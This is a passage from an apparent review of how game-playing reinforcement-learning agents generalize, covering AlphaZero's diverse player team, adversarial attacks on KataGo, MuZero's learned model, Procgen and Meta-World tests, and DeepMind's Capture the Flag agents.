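AlphaZero's moves in positions where a capture throws away the win could help show whether it plays for material. Both puzzle sets include such a position, from a 1970 game between Arshak Petrosian and László Hazai. Hazai was losing and offered his queen. Petrosian took it, which let Hazai lock the position and draw. Petrosian was presumably trying to win, so a program that made the same mistake would not necessarily be playing for material. Declining the queen would be good evidence that it was not, but the study does not report what AlphaZero did in this position.

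### A team of ten players

Training can't include every strange position, so Zahavy and colleagues tried a more general kind of variety. They trained a team of ten players that share one network, with an extra input that specifies which player the network acts as. Player 0 receives a reward only for the result of the game. The other nine also receive a bonus for playing differently from the rest of the team.

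To calculate the bonus, the program tracks where each player's pieces stand on average over its games and finds the teammate with the most similar average. Let d be the distance between the two averages and ℓ the distance the designers chose as a target. The program rewards a player for board positions that are more typical of it than of that teammate, and multiplies this reward by

1 − (d/ℓ)³

At half the target distance the multiplier is 0.875, so the two players move apart. At the target distance it is zero, and only the result of the game matters. At one and a half times the target it is about −2.4, which pulls them back together. This keeps players from becoming different in ways that hurt their play, for example by making bad moves that nobody else makes.

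The players developed different styles. Some castled earlier than others, and one preferred to develop its king's bishop on the side of the board. All ten beat plain AlphaZero in a match, by 21 to 30 Elo points, although nine had trained for something besides winning. Player 0 was the strongest, with a lead of 30 points. It had the same reward as AlphaZero, and the whole team had played no more training games than AlphaZero, so its lead probably comes from the more varied games used to train the shared network.

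The team gained 50 Elo points overall by using a different player for each opening. The match used 74 openings that the grandmaster Matthew Sadler had chosen to give one side a large advantage. Each program played both sides and used 400 simulations per move. The researchers repeated the match with 500 random seeds. For each game, they picked the player that had scored best from that opening in the other repetitions against the same opponent. The team scored 57.18% this way, and player 0 alone scored 54.25%. The extra 20 Elo points therefore depend on the results of other games from the same opening, which a team would not have when meeting a new opponent.

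For the puzzles, the researchers used only the search results, not the solutions, to choose a player. With full training and 100 million simulations, the team solved 78% of a set of 200 positions collected by computer chess enthusiasts, while plain AlphaZero solved 66%. On the Penrose set, the team solved 50%, no better than player 0 alone. Even if a position counts as solved when any of the ten players judged it correctly, the team solved 29 of the 53 positions, only five more than AlphaZero.

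These extra solutions include two notoriously difficult Penrose positions that no player had trained on, so general variety did help with some unfamiliar positions. But it helped far less than training on the positions themselves, after which even the weaker fast version solved 51 of 53.

Part of the team's advantage also came from random variation between training runs. Three copies of plain AlphaZero, trained with different random seeds but otherwise identical, together solved more puzzles than the first copy alone. Some of AlphaZero's blind spots therefore depend on the particular training run, and another run of the same method can avoid them.

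### Go programs and opponents trained to beat them

An opponent can also search for a program's blind spots and steer the game into them. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained such an opponent against KataGo, an open-source Go program that learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does. The opponent beat a superhuman version of KataGo in 97.3% of 1,000 games, although amateur players can beat this opponent. KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games when it ran 10 million simulations per move. For most of a typical lost game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 99%, and it often detected the danger only one move before losing a large group of stones. As with the Penrose positions, this looks like misjudgement, since KataGo gave no sign of playing for anything except a win.

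KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its self-play games from positions typical of the attack. The original attacker then lost all 50 games against one of the new networks, but after further training it won 47% against the same network with more search. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, beat later versions too, once with a different kind of attack. They also trained a copy of KataGo for nine rounds against successively newer attackers. The final version could beat all the earlier attackers but lost 42% of its games to the last attacker, even with 65,536 simulations per move. *Beyond the Board*, FAR.AI's 2024 account of this work, concludes that the robustness "does not transfer to unseen adversaries". The added variety in training fixed the known forms of the weakness and made new attacks harder to find, but it did not remove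 the weakness in general. To a human player, the successful variants differ only slightly and are about equally easy to defend against.

Changing the network's design has not solved the problem either. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, trained two networks on the same human games. The one designed to combine information from across the whole board cut the attack's estimated chance of success from 70% to 24%, but this was tested only on 24 recorded games with the known attack. When Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with another network of this type through self-play, a newly adapted attacker beat it in 78% of games. They suspect that self-play is the cause, because an agent that only plays its equal may never explore the positions it misjudges. According to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a Chinese news report, Ke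 Jie said in an August 2026 livestream that people could still beat the best Go programs by playing chaotically, though his remark is weaker evidence than the matches.

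## MuZero with a learned model, on few and on many levels

AlphaZero's search used the exact rules of the game, even in positions that its network misjudged. MuZero searches in much the same way, but it has to learn what its moves lead to, when a game is over and who has won. Its results therefore help show how much AlphaZero depended on the rules in its code. Researchers have also compared MuZero with similar agents that don't plan, and trained it on anything from ten game levels to an unlimited supply. These experiments let us separate the effects of design from those of varied training better than AlphaZero's matches do.

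### How MuZero plans without the rules

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero's model as three functions, each a neural network, that are trained together.

- The representation function, h, turns recent observations into a grid of numbers called a hidden state. In Atari, the observations are the last 32 frames and the actions that led to them.
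- The dynamics function, g, takes a hidden state and a possible move, and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state.
- The prediction function, f, takes a hidden state and returns move priors and a value estimate, as AlphaZero's network does for a board position.

Suppose MuZero has learned the maze game in which reaching the red cross earns +1 and every other move earns −0.1, and is five moves from the cross. h turns the picture into a hidden state. A simulation then tries moving up, and g returns a reward of −0.1 and a second hidden state. The simulation next tries moving right, and g returns another −0.1 and a third hidden state. No code works out where the agent would be standing after either move. If the simulation stops there, f gives the value of the third state, which should be about 0.8 with three moves left. The search then values the first move at −0.1 − 0.1 + 0.8 =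 0.6, ignoring the small discount MuZero applies to later rewards in video games.

To train the model, MuZero takes a position from a recorded game, encodes it with h and applies g to the five moves that actually followed. It then adjusts the network's weights, θ, to reduce

Σ [ℓʳ(u, r) + ℓᵛ(z, v) + ℓᵖ(π, p)] + c‖θ‖²

The sum runs over the starting position and the five later steps, and each ℓ measures an error. The first term is new and compares the predicted reward r with the actual reward u. The priors p and, in board games, the value estimate v have the same targets as in AlphaZero. An Atari game can last half an hour, so the target z for Atari is the reward from the next ten moves plus the search's estimate of the reward after that.

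None of these terms requires the hidden state to resemble the board or the screen. The model only has to predict rewards, values and moves, so the hidden state can leave out anything that doesn't help with those predictions.

MuZero's search uses g instead of AlphaZero's coded rules to get from one situation to the next. The program still gives MuZero the legal moves in the actual position, but deeper in the search only a low prior discourages an illegal move. The network learns these low priors because illegal moves never occur in its games. The search can also continue past the end of a game. Training treats a finished game as a situation that never changes, so the value estimate should stay at the final result.

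Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, tested whether MuZero learns a substitute for the win rule coded into AlphaZero. They trained small versions of MuZero with an additional network, a decoder, that turns hidden states back into pictures. In Gomoku, where a player wins by getting five stones in a row, one search continued after Black had won and completed a row for White, but the value estimate still favoured Black. Over 500 games, the estimates stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end of the game. MuZero had therefore learned a fair substitute for the coded rule in familiar games.

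### Board games and 57 Atari games

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, although each of its evaluations used a smaller network. In Go it also benefited from longer searches. It had trained with searches of about 0.1 seconds, but it still matched AlphaZero, which searched with perfect rules, when given up to 10 seconds per move. MuZero therefore didn't need coded rules inside its search to play at this level. Schrittwieser and colleagues report no matches from set openings or composed positions, so we don't know whether MuZero would have done as well as AlphaZero there.

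For Atari, DeepMind trained a separate network on each of 57 games and compared MuZero's scores with those of a random player and a human tester. In *Ms. Pacman*, the random player scored about 307, the human 6,952 and MuZero 243,401, so MuZero's normalised score is (243,401 − 307) / (6,952 − 307), or about 3,660%. Its median normalised score across the 57 games was 2,041%, against 1,921% for R2D2, the best earlier agent, which did not plan. MuZero scored below the human in six games. It scored 0 in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player must make a long series of correct moves before the first reward.

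These scores measure skill very well but hardly measure generalization. Each network was tested on the game it had played for 20 billion frames, with the same screens, enemies and rewards. The Atari simulator is deterministic, so the same actions always produce the same game, and an agent could do well by repeating a memorised sequence. To make this harder, the testers began each game with a random number of idle steps, up to 30.

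MuZero's developers also tested it from situations taken from expert human play, much like AlphaZero's matches from human openings. It beat the human score in the same 51 games as before, and many of its scores barely changed. But its score fell from 72,276 to 39,302 in *Q\*bert* and from 6,683 to 3,391 in *Gravitar*, while the human scores in these games fell by about a tenth or less. MuZero may have been weaker in situations it would not have reached itself, although the drops could have other causes.

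*One Model for All Tasks* (2025) describes ScaleZero, a planning agent whose single network was trained on 26 Atari games at once. It had a higher mean score than 26 separately trained agents but a lower median, so its advantage came from large gains on a minority of games. ScaleZero was tested on the games it had trained on, so this result doesn't measure how it would handle a new game either.

### Where the learned model is accurate

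Search is only useful if the model correctly predicts what happens after moves the agent doesn't usually make. In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues tested this on *Breakout* and two simple control problems, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft. They trained 20 to 30 agents for each. From situations the agents often reached, the researchers played the same sequence of moves in the real game and in the learned model. They measured the model's error as the difference between the total reward in the game and the total the model predicted, with later rewards discounted.

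When the moves came from MuZero's own play, the error was close to zero over one or two steps but grew with every further step, even within the five or ten steps that the model was trained to predict. He et al. then tried every possible sequence of eight moves in the pole problem and four moves in the other two. The error tended to be larger for sequences that MuZero was less likely to play.

The researchers also used models from early in training to evaluate the same agent's later, better policies. The errors were large in both control problems. If a model's predictions don't show that a better policy is better, searching further with that model won't find that policy.

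In the last experiment, He and colleagues removed the network's guidance from the search by giving every move the same prior and replacing the value estimates with random play inside the model. This unguided search worked to some extent for the pole, but failed completely in the spacecraft problem and *Breakout*. When they restored the usual priors, planning improved on the priors alone in the two control problems, though by much less than planning with the real rules did. In *Breakout* it did not improve on the priors.

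He et al. found that the priors in MuZero both point the search to promising moves and keep it close to the agent's usual play, where the model is accurate. In the pole problem, the model's errors were smaller on lines explored with the normal priors than on lines explored with equal priors.

These tests used unfamiliar moves from familiar situations. Guei and colleagues tested unfamiliar situations, taken from games played at the very start of training, which the finished agents no longer encountered. Their decoder drew these less accurately, with stones in the wrong places in board games and missing bricks or ghosts in Atari games. The errors that built up as the model predicted further ahead were also generally larger than in familiar situations.

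The same study helps explain why MuZero plays so well despite this. The search averages many value estimates, and in Go some are too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel. Larger searches kept improving play in Go and Gomoku. In *Breakout* and *Ms. Pacman*, where the model was less accurate, scores fell once the search used thousands of simulations.

How well a model predicts in new places also depends on the form of its input. In *Before We Adapt*, Mesbah and Wu (2026) trained two types of model in one room of a simple four-room world and tested their predictions in the other rooms, where movement worked the same way. Errors rose when the input was the agent's position in the whole world, because the new rooms had coordinates the models had never seen. Errors were much more stable when the input was the distance to nearby obstacles. Mesbah and Wu chose the distance input to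 suit this kind of change, and they measured only the models' predictions, not how well an agent performed using them.

MuZero's strength in ordinary games therefore doesn't mean that it could work out how to win from a very strange position. The right move there may be one that it rarely plays, and its model is least reliable for such moves. An experimenter could change AlphaZero's winning rule by editing the search code, but MuZero would have to learn the new rule through further training.

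A learned model can also be wrong about the goal. Suppose the cross was in the upper right corner of every training maze. A model that predicts +1 for reaching the corner would then be as accurate in training as one that predicts +1 for reaching the cross. If MuZero learned the first and the experimenter moved the cross, its search would find the shortest route to the corner. Planning would make the agent better at pursuing the proxy, and nothing in the search would reveal the mistake. If the model predicted the reward correctly but was wrong about where the walls were, MuZero would head for the cross and get stuck, which is a capability failure. He et al. measured errors in total reward, which could come from either source, and didn't examine whether the errors favoured some other aim.

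### What planning contributes

MuZero uses search to choose moves during training, to produce the improved moves that its network learns to imitate, and to choose moves when the trained agent is tested. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) switched these three uses on and off in eight tasks, including two Atari games, Go on a small board, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and three control problems. They scaled the scores so that an untrained network got 0% and full MuZero got 100%.

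An agent that looked only one step ahead when learning, and never used the full search, had a median score of 46.7%. Using the search only to improve what the network learned raised this to 68.5%, and using it only to choose moves in training raised it to 66.7%. Using it for both raised the median to 90.3%, even though the agent did not search when tested. The trained network had therefore already absorbed most of the benefit of planning, except in small-board Go and Acrobot, a task of swinging up a jointed arm, where searching during the test helped a great deal.

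Agents that searched only two steps ahead during training still learned reasonably strong policies, even in Sokoban and Go.

Hamrick and colleagues also tested whether search helps in new environments. They trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes of *Minipacman*, a simplified *Ms. Pacman* with generated mazes, and then tested them on mazes of a different type. With the learned model, more search improved scores very slightly up to 125 simulations per move, then lowered them sharply. With the game's real simulator instead, the gains were larger, especially for agents trained on few mazes, but scores levelled off far below what an agent could reach by training on the new mazes. Searching with the exact rules could not make up for a network that evaluated the new mazes poorly, just as AlphaZero's coded rules were not enough in Penrose's position.

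Another test showed that the search relies heavily on the priors. The researchers replaced tree search with breadth-first search, which examines all moves equally instead of concentrating on likely ones. Scores fell sharply, even with the real simulator. In Sokoban, following the priors worked much better than choosing the move with the highest value estimate. The value estimates were unreliable for moves the agent seldom made, so any search that gave those moves much weight produced poor choices.

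Hamrick and colleagues conclude from this that a good model won't make up for policy and value estimates that don't generalise, and that it is unclear whether an agent needs the model at all if those estimates do generalise. However, all the agents in their maze experiment had trained with planning. To find out whether planning in training helps an agent generalise, we also need to test agents that never planned.

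### Design and number of levels in Procgen

In *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) made this comparison on Procgen, a set of 16 video games that generate their own levels. Each agent trained on 500 levels of a game for 30 million frames, then played new levels from the same generator. The scores below are averages over the games, with each game's scores scaled so that 0 is the benchmark's minimum and 1 is its maximum.

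For comparison, the researchers built a Q-learning agent, which predicts the future reward for each available move and normally plays the one with the highest prediction. It had the same network structure as MuZero and stored and reused experience the same way, but did no planning. A second version also learned to predict rewards and values five steps ahead, as MuZero does, but still chose moves without a search.

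The researchers also gave MuZero training tasks that don't depend on reward, which is called self-supervision. In reconstruction, the agent redraws the screen from its internal representation of the game. In contrastive learning, it picks out the true future observation from a set of false ones. In self-prediction, it predicts what its internal representation will be later.

| Agent, trained on 500 levels | Training levels | New levels |
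|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Q-learning with a learned model | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Q-learning with a model and reconstruction | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| MuZero | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| MuZero with reconstruction | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| MuZero with contrastive learning | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| MuZero with self-prediction | 0.79 | 0.64 |

Learning a model added 0.09 to Q-learning's score on new levels, even though the agent never planned with it. Full MuZero, which does plan, scored another 0.05 higher on new levels and 0.12 higher on the training levels, so planning helped more on familiar levels. Q-learning with a model and reconstruction scored slightly higher on new levels than plain MuZero, but training runs varied enough that the difference could be due to chance.

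Self-supervision, by contrast, helped more on new levels than on training levels. Contrastive learning raised MuZero's score by 0.06 on training levels and 0.13 on new ones. Anand and colleagues found that self-supervised agents generally did better on new levels than plain MuZero agents with the same training score. Self-supervision therefore seems to improve generalization as well as skill.

More recent work also suggests that learning to predict can matter more than planning. *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares MR.Q, a model-free agent that learns by predicting what comes next, with Newt, an agent built around a learned model of its surroundings (a world model). MR.Q matched or beat Newt on Atari and on two sets of control problems. Without further training, it also did better on most tasks that neither agent had trained on.

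The results behind these averages differ widely between games. In *Fruitbot*, plain MuZero scored 0.31 on new levels and Q-learning 0.69. Anand and colleagues attribute such results to planning with a poor model, and reconstruction did raise MuZero's score to 0.57. In *Chaser*, plain MuZero's hidden states encoded the player's exact position at the current step but not five steps ahead. Reconstruction fixed this but left the score at 0.24, while contrastive learning and self-prediction each raised it to 0.89. In *Maze*, MuZero scored 0.58 on training levels and −0.25 on new ones, which is below the benchmark's nominal minimum. None of the seven agents scored above −0.19 on the new *Maze* levels.

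Anand and colleagues then varied the number of training levels. These are the scores on new levels:

| Training levels | MuZero | With reconstruction | With contrastive learning | With self-prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| 500 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Unlimited | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

Plain MuZero scored between 0.71 and 0.73 on its training levels in all four cases, but its scores on new levels ranged from 0.07 to 0.68. Performance on the training levels therefore didn't show how well the agents would do on new ones. The agents had the same design and amount of training, so the difference came from the number of training levels.

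The benefit of self-supervision also depended on the number of levels. It added at most 0.06 with 10 levels and between 0.11 and 0.18 with 100. MuZero with contrastive learning did nearly as well when trained on 100 levels as plain MuZero did with 500. A better design could therefore replace some of the variety in training, but only when training was already reasonably varied.

The results for 10 and 100 levels come from one training run per agent, so small differences in those rows mean little. The researchers also did not train the Q-learning agent on different numbers of levels, so we don't know whether planning helps more with few levels or with many.

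*Stack more levels* (2026) reports that the number of training levels has a similar effect on agents that don't plan. Its Super Mario agents each had one of three playing styles, called runner, collector and killer, and trained on between 100 and 50,000 levels. On 1,000 new levels, the runner's win rate rose from 9.1% to 64.8% and the collector's from 20.2% to 85.5%. The runner already won 63.0% of the time after training on 10,000 levels. The killer's win rate was 82.3% with 10,000 levels but only 68.0% with 50,000. All the agents trained for the same total time, so those with more levels played each one less often, and the paper suggests that the killer's riskier style needed more practice.

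More levels from one generator cover its range more densely but don't extend it. They also don't settle which goal the agent is pursuing. In CoinRun, one of the 16 Procgen games, the goal is to collect a coin, but Langosco and colleagues' agent learned to run to the far end of the level.

### From new levels to new tasks

In Procgen, the agent's task stays the same on new levels. Anand and colleagues used Meta-World, a set of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, to test what happens when the task changes. In the easiest test, only the goal position was new. MuZero succeeded every time at reaching, pushing, and picking up and placing objects, and Q-learning succeeded at least 97.5% of the time.

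In the harder tests, ML-10 and ML-45, an agent trains on 10 or 45 tasks and is then tested on new tasks with different rewards. The last column shows the success rate after another 10 million frames of training on the new tasks.

| Test and agent | Training tasks | New tasks, zero-shot | New tasks, after more training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML-10, Q-learning | 85.2% | 6.8% | 80.1% |
| ML-10, MuZero | 97.6% | 26.5% | 94.1% |
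| ML-45, Q-learning | 55.9% | 10.8% | 78.1% |
| ML-45, MuZero | 77.2% | 17.7% | 76.7% |

MuZero did better than Q-learning on new tasks without further training, but it still failed most of the time. Self-supervision had helped a lot with new levels, but it did not clearly help with new tasks and often lowered the zero-shot success rate. On ML-10, contrastive learning reduced that rate from 26.5% to 17.0%.

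The agents had to infer the new task from camera images and a record of recent rewards. A low score could therefore mean that MuZero couldn't perform the movement, that it hadn't discovered which movement earned a reward, or that it was skilfully carrying out one of its old tasks. Only the last would be goal misgeneralization, and success rates don't show which explanation is correct.

Anand and colleagues suggest several causes. MuZero collected its data while pursuing the training tasks, so its model may be inaccurate for movements those tasks didn't require. The model also learned mainly from the rewards of those tasks, and may have left out features that matter only for others. Even an agent with a good model has to explore to discover the new reward, and MuZero's memory of 15 frames may be too short for that. The first two explanations fit He and colleagues' findings, because a model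 that learns only what its usual play requires will be of limited use for anything else.

MuZero's zero-shot success was lower on ML-45 than on ML-10, but this doesn't show that training on more tasks made it worse. The two tests used different sets of new tasks, and the agents trained for 50 million frames in both, so they practiced each of the 45 tasks far less. Comparisons with other papers need even more care. *Meta-World+* (2025) found that researchers had used versions of the benchmark with different reward functions, which led to wrong conclusions about which methods were better. Anand and colleagues used one version for all their own agents, so their comparison of MuZero with Q-learning doesn't have this problem.

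A theoretical result links the variety of an agent's goals to the quality of its model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider agents that receive a goal as an input, such as reaching certain states in a certain order. They prove that if an agent achieves a sufficiently varied set of such goals nearly as often as the best possible agent, anyone can reconstruct a model of its environment from its choices alone. This holds whether or not the designers built in a model or a search. Let P be the true probability that an action leads to a particular state. If the agent can handle goals with up to n steps, and its success rate falls short of the best possible by at most a fraction δ, the error in the reconstructed probability is at most

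√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For n = 51, δ = 0.1 and P = 0.5, the error is at most about 0.11, so the agent's choices contain a fairly good estimate of P. If P is 0.01, the bound on the error is about 0.02, twice P itself, so the agent could be highly competent without having learned that the event can happen at all.

The proof assumes that the agent sees the full state of its environment and can get from any state to any other, which is impossible within a game of chess. It also requires the agent to pursue varied goals that take more than one step. Richens and colleagues show that an agent that pursues only the immediate result of its next action need not learn a model. A MuZero agent trained on one game has a single fixed objective, so the theorem does not guarantee that its choices encode an accurate model of everything that could happen in that game.

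## Capture the Flag agents on new maps with new teammates

Unlike AlphaZero and MuZero, DeepMind's Capture the Flag agents don't search before they move. A neural network chooses each agent's actions directly from what the agent sees. The agents still beat experienced human players on maps that neither side had seen, with changing teammates, which suggests that robust play doesn't require search.

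### The game and its maps

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, used a modified version of Quake III Arena (1999). Two teams try to take each other's flag. A player picks up the opposing flag by touching it and captures it by carrying it back to their own flag, which must be in its place. Players can tag opponents with a laser-like gadget. A tagged player drops any flag they are carrying and reappears at their base after a delay. The team with more captures after five minutes wins.

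Each player sees only their own first-person view, and the agents cannot send each other messages.

The indoor maps are mazes of rooms and corridors on a square grid. For every training game, a program places rooms at random, joins them with corridors and removes the dead ends. It then copies half the map, turned by 180 degrees, so that neither team has an advantage, and rotates the whole map at random so that agents can't use the sky as a compass. The outdoor maps are open, hilly landscapes with rocks and cacti. The researchers generated 1,000 of these and reserved 10 for evaluation.

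### How the For The Win agent works

DeepMind called its agent For The Win, or FTW. It receives an 84-by-84-pixel image fifteen times a second and each time picks one of 540 combinations of turning, moving, jumping and tagging.

One network condenses the image and passes the result to two recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next. The fast one updates at every step and the slow one only every 5 to 20 steps, or roughly once a second. The slow network predicts how the fast network's internal summary of the game will develop until the next slow update. The fast network corrects this prediction as new images arrive, but training penalises large corrections. This design is meant to make the agent's actions coherent over time. The two recurrent networks share an external memory, where the agent can store information and look it up later in the game.

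The researchers trained 30 agents at once, in games of two against two. For each game, the program picked one agent at random and then three others, favouring those of similar strength to the first. An agent that the first would beat five times out of six was about a seventh as likely to be picked as an evenly matched one. The program then split the four into teams at random, so an agent's teammate and opponents kept changing.

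Agents rewarded only for winning learned nothing, because that reward arrives once every 4,500 steps. The learning algorithm also discounts later rewards by 1% per step, so a reward loses half its value for every 4.6 seconds of delay, and a win one minute away counts for about 0.0001 of an immediate win.

Quake's own scoring system awards points much more often. It distinguishes 13 events, nine of which concern the flags:

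| Flag event | By the agent | By its teammate | By an opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capturing the flag | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Picking up the flag | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Returning the flag | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The other four are tagging an opponent who has the flag (2 points), tagging one who doesn't (1 point), and being tagged with or without the flag (0 points each).

These points do not reliably reflect who wins. Suppose an agent picks up and captures the flag three times while the opponents capture it four times. The agent collects 3 × 1 + 3 × 6 = 21 points and loses. If it picks up and captures the flag twice and the opponents never capture it, the agent collects 14 points and wins. An agent trained on these points would prefer the first game.

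FTW agents therefore have their own reward for each event, and these rewards change during training. For example, if an opponent's capture subtracted 6 points, the first game would be worth −3 and the second would still be worth 14.

### Two objectives, one inside the other

Jaderberg and colleagues describe the training as two nested problems. The inner objective is

J_inner(π | w) = E[ Σ γᵗ · w(ρₜ) ]

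Here π is the agent's policy, ρₜ is the game event at step t, if there is one, and w is the agent's own table of rewards for the 13 events. The 1% discount comes from setting γ to 0.99. The sum runs over the whole game, and E is the average over maps, teammates and opponents. The policy should collect as much of the agent's own reward as possible, with earlier rewards counting more.

The outer objective is

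J_outer(w, φ) = E[ P(the agent's team wins) ]

φ stands for settings such as the learning rate. The outer problem is to find rewards and settings such that an agent trained on them wins as often as possible.

Reinforcement learning handles the inner problem, and population-based training handles the outer one. From time to time, population-based training compares two agents' Elo ratings. If one agent is clearly weaker, its network, rewards and settings are replaced with copies of the stronger agent's. Each copied reward or setting then has a 5% chance of rising or falling by 20%. The agent plays at least 1,000 games before it can change again.

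Each agent's network was updated far more often than its internal rewards could be. Over about 450,000 games, the network received around 625,000 updates based on those rewards. Winning and losing could change the rewards themselves at most about 450 times, because each change was followed by a wait of 1,000 games.

*Capture the Flag*, DeepMind's later account of the project (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019), describes the agents as learning from a single signal per match, whether their team won. This slightly understates the designers' guidance. They chose the 13 events and started every agent with positive rewards for its own side's successes and negative ones for its opponents'. Evolution changed these rewards by a fifth at a time, which never changes a number's sign, so it could adjust how much each event mattered but not whether it was good or bad.

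### Winning, or the events that pay

An FTW agent could be playing to win or playing for the events that give it internal reward. The training method supports the second explanation more. AlphaZero's value estimate predicts the result of the game, while an FTW agent's predicts its internal reward over the next several seconds. The agent gets the same reward for a capture whether its team is tied or ten flags ahead.

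Changes during training also fit this answer. Early on, the agents had a large reward for picking up the opposing flag. Evolution later shrank this reward and roughly doubled both the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an opponent capturing the flag. Over the same period the agents spent more time defending their base, which matches the change in rewards, although more experience could also have produced some of this shift.

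The margins of victory also suggest that the FTW agents sought captures for their own sake, not only as a way to win. In games between two FTW agents and two humans, the agents captured 16 more flags on average. A player who cared only about winning could stop long before that. AlphaGo gave up points for nothing once its lead was safe, but there is no sign that the FTW agents eased off. This is weak evidence, since more captures also make a lead safer, and an agent may just repeat what has worked.

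A better test would start games with one team a flag ahead and 30 seconds left. An agent playing to win should stay back and defend, while one playing for captures should keep attacking. Jaderberg and colleagues don't report how the agents' play depended on the score.

The internal rewards are proxies for winning, as the upper right corner was a proxy for the cheese in the mazes of Langosco and colleagues. A new maze can have the cheese somewhere other than the corner, but on any Capture the Flag map the rules give the win to the team with more captures. The outer process also kept replacing agents whose rewards led them to lose. So the FTW agents could pursue a proxy and still play to win on every map in the tests.

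### Larger maps and other team sizes

Every indoor test map was new to the agents, but most were new only in the weak sense, because they came from the same generator as the training maps. The tests of map size and team size differed more from the training conditions.

The agents had trained on indoor maps 13 or 17 cells wide, always in teams of two. Jaderberg and colleagues tested them on maps up to 21 cells wide, which have about 50% more area than the largest training maps, and in teams of one to four. They drew teammates and opponents at random from a mix of FTW agents, simpler learning agents and the scripted bots that come with Quake. They found that the agents coped with all these changes.

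Win rates only compare players with each other, so the learning agents' ranking could have stayed the same even if they had all played worse on large maps. The bots are a useful reference because their scripts have access to the full map layout, so a new map doesn't handicap them. On indoor maps, two FTW agents beat two mid-level bots almost every time.

The researchers treated a team's strength as the sum of its members' Elo ratings. These ratings can show that an agent usually helps whichever team it joins, but not that two particular players work badly together.

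Some of what the agents had learned would be useful on any map. The researchers took 200 yes-or-no facts about the game, such as whether the agent had recently seen its teammate, and used a simple statistical model to try to read each one from the state of the agent's networks. Nobody had trained the agents to represent these facts. On whether both flags were lying away from their bases, the model scored 91% for the FTW agent and 70% for an agent trained by ordinary self-play, while guessing would score 50%. One artificial neuron was active only when the agent's teammate held the flag. On a new indoor map, once an agent had found the entrances to both bases, it mostly recalled memories it had stored there. Knowing such facts would be equally useful for winning and for collecting event rewards, so these results don't show which of the two an agent pursues.

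### Playing with and against people

Forty people with experience of first-person games took part in five tournaments of eight players each. After two practice games against bots, each person played seven games on new indoor maps with randomly chosen teammates and opponents. They weren't told which players were agents and couldn't talk to each other.

No team of two humans beat a team of two FTW agents. A human paired with an agent beat two agents about 5% of the time. In a survey reported by Jaderberg and colleagues, participants rated the agents as more collaborative than the other humans. So the agents could play alongside people they had never trained with, but the human participants were strangers who could not speak to each other, which is a low standard for teamwork. The better results with an agent partner may not reflect teamwork, since a strong player who mostly plays alone would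 also improve a partner's results.

Fast reactions could explain part of the agents' success. Agents took an average of 258 milliseconds to try to tag an opponent who came into view, while humans took 559. The agents succeeded in 80% of their attempts, compared with 48% for humans. But humans had sharper vision and finer controls, and 17% of their successful tags were at long range, compared with 0.5% of the agents'.

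The researchers first handicapped trained agents by making some of their successful tags fail. With a tagging accuracy of about 40%, below the human level, a pair of agents still beat the mid-level bots 90% of the time. The researchers later trained new agents with a 267-millisecond delay before each image reached them, comparable to a human player's reaction time. Strong human players won 21% of their games against these agents, and intermediate players won 12%. The delayed agents made about as many tags as the humans but picked up, captured and recovered more flags.

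People had a better chance against the delayed agents, so speed mattered. But the agents were still better at handling the flags, even when they were no longer better at tagging.

### Two professionals look for a weakness

People had little time during the tournament to learn how the agents played. In a separate study, Jaderberg and colleagues asked two professional games testers to find a way to beat a fixed pair of FTW agents. Unlike the tournament players, the testers could talk to each other throughout.

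They began on a single, particularly complex map that the agents had never trained on. They played exploratory games, drew the map and studied the routes the agents tended to take, then coordinated their attacks to avoid those routes. After six hours they were winning consistently.

The researchers next gave the testers a newly generated map for every game. The testers found no reliable way to win. They won 25% of the games, drew 6.3% and lost the rest.

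The main text of the 2018 study reports only this second result, which it says came after twelve hours of practice. The defeat on the fixed map is in the supplement. IEEE Spectrum pointed out that the version published in *Science* also omitted the defeat.

On the fixed map, the agents had predictable habits and could not change them when opponents took advantage, because their networks did not learn between games. The testers learned from every game. An opponent that adapts would have started to vary its routes or guard the ones the testers used. KataGo likewise kept losing to the same attack. The testers found their strategy without a computer, though it depended on knowing one map very well.

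Losing this way is a capability failure. The agents apparently kept pursuing the flags by their usual routes, and nothing in the study's report indicates that they had another goal.

The changing maps show that the testers' winning strategy depended on knowing the map and the agents' skill did not. But these conditions also favored the agents, which had played the equivalent of more than four years of games, nearly all on unfamiliar maps. The testers had a few hours, and each new map made their earlier notes useless. The result therefore doesn't rule out a weakness that would carry over from map to map. In Go, researchers found KataGo's weakness only by training a program to look for it.

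The researchers don't report the number of games, which may also have been small. The percentages fit 4 wins and 1 draw in 16 games. If there were only 16, the testers' true chance of winning could plausibly have been anywhere from under 10% to about 50%. The testers later won 30% of their games against the delayed agents.

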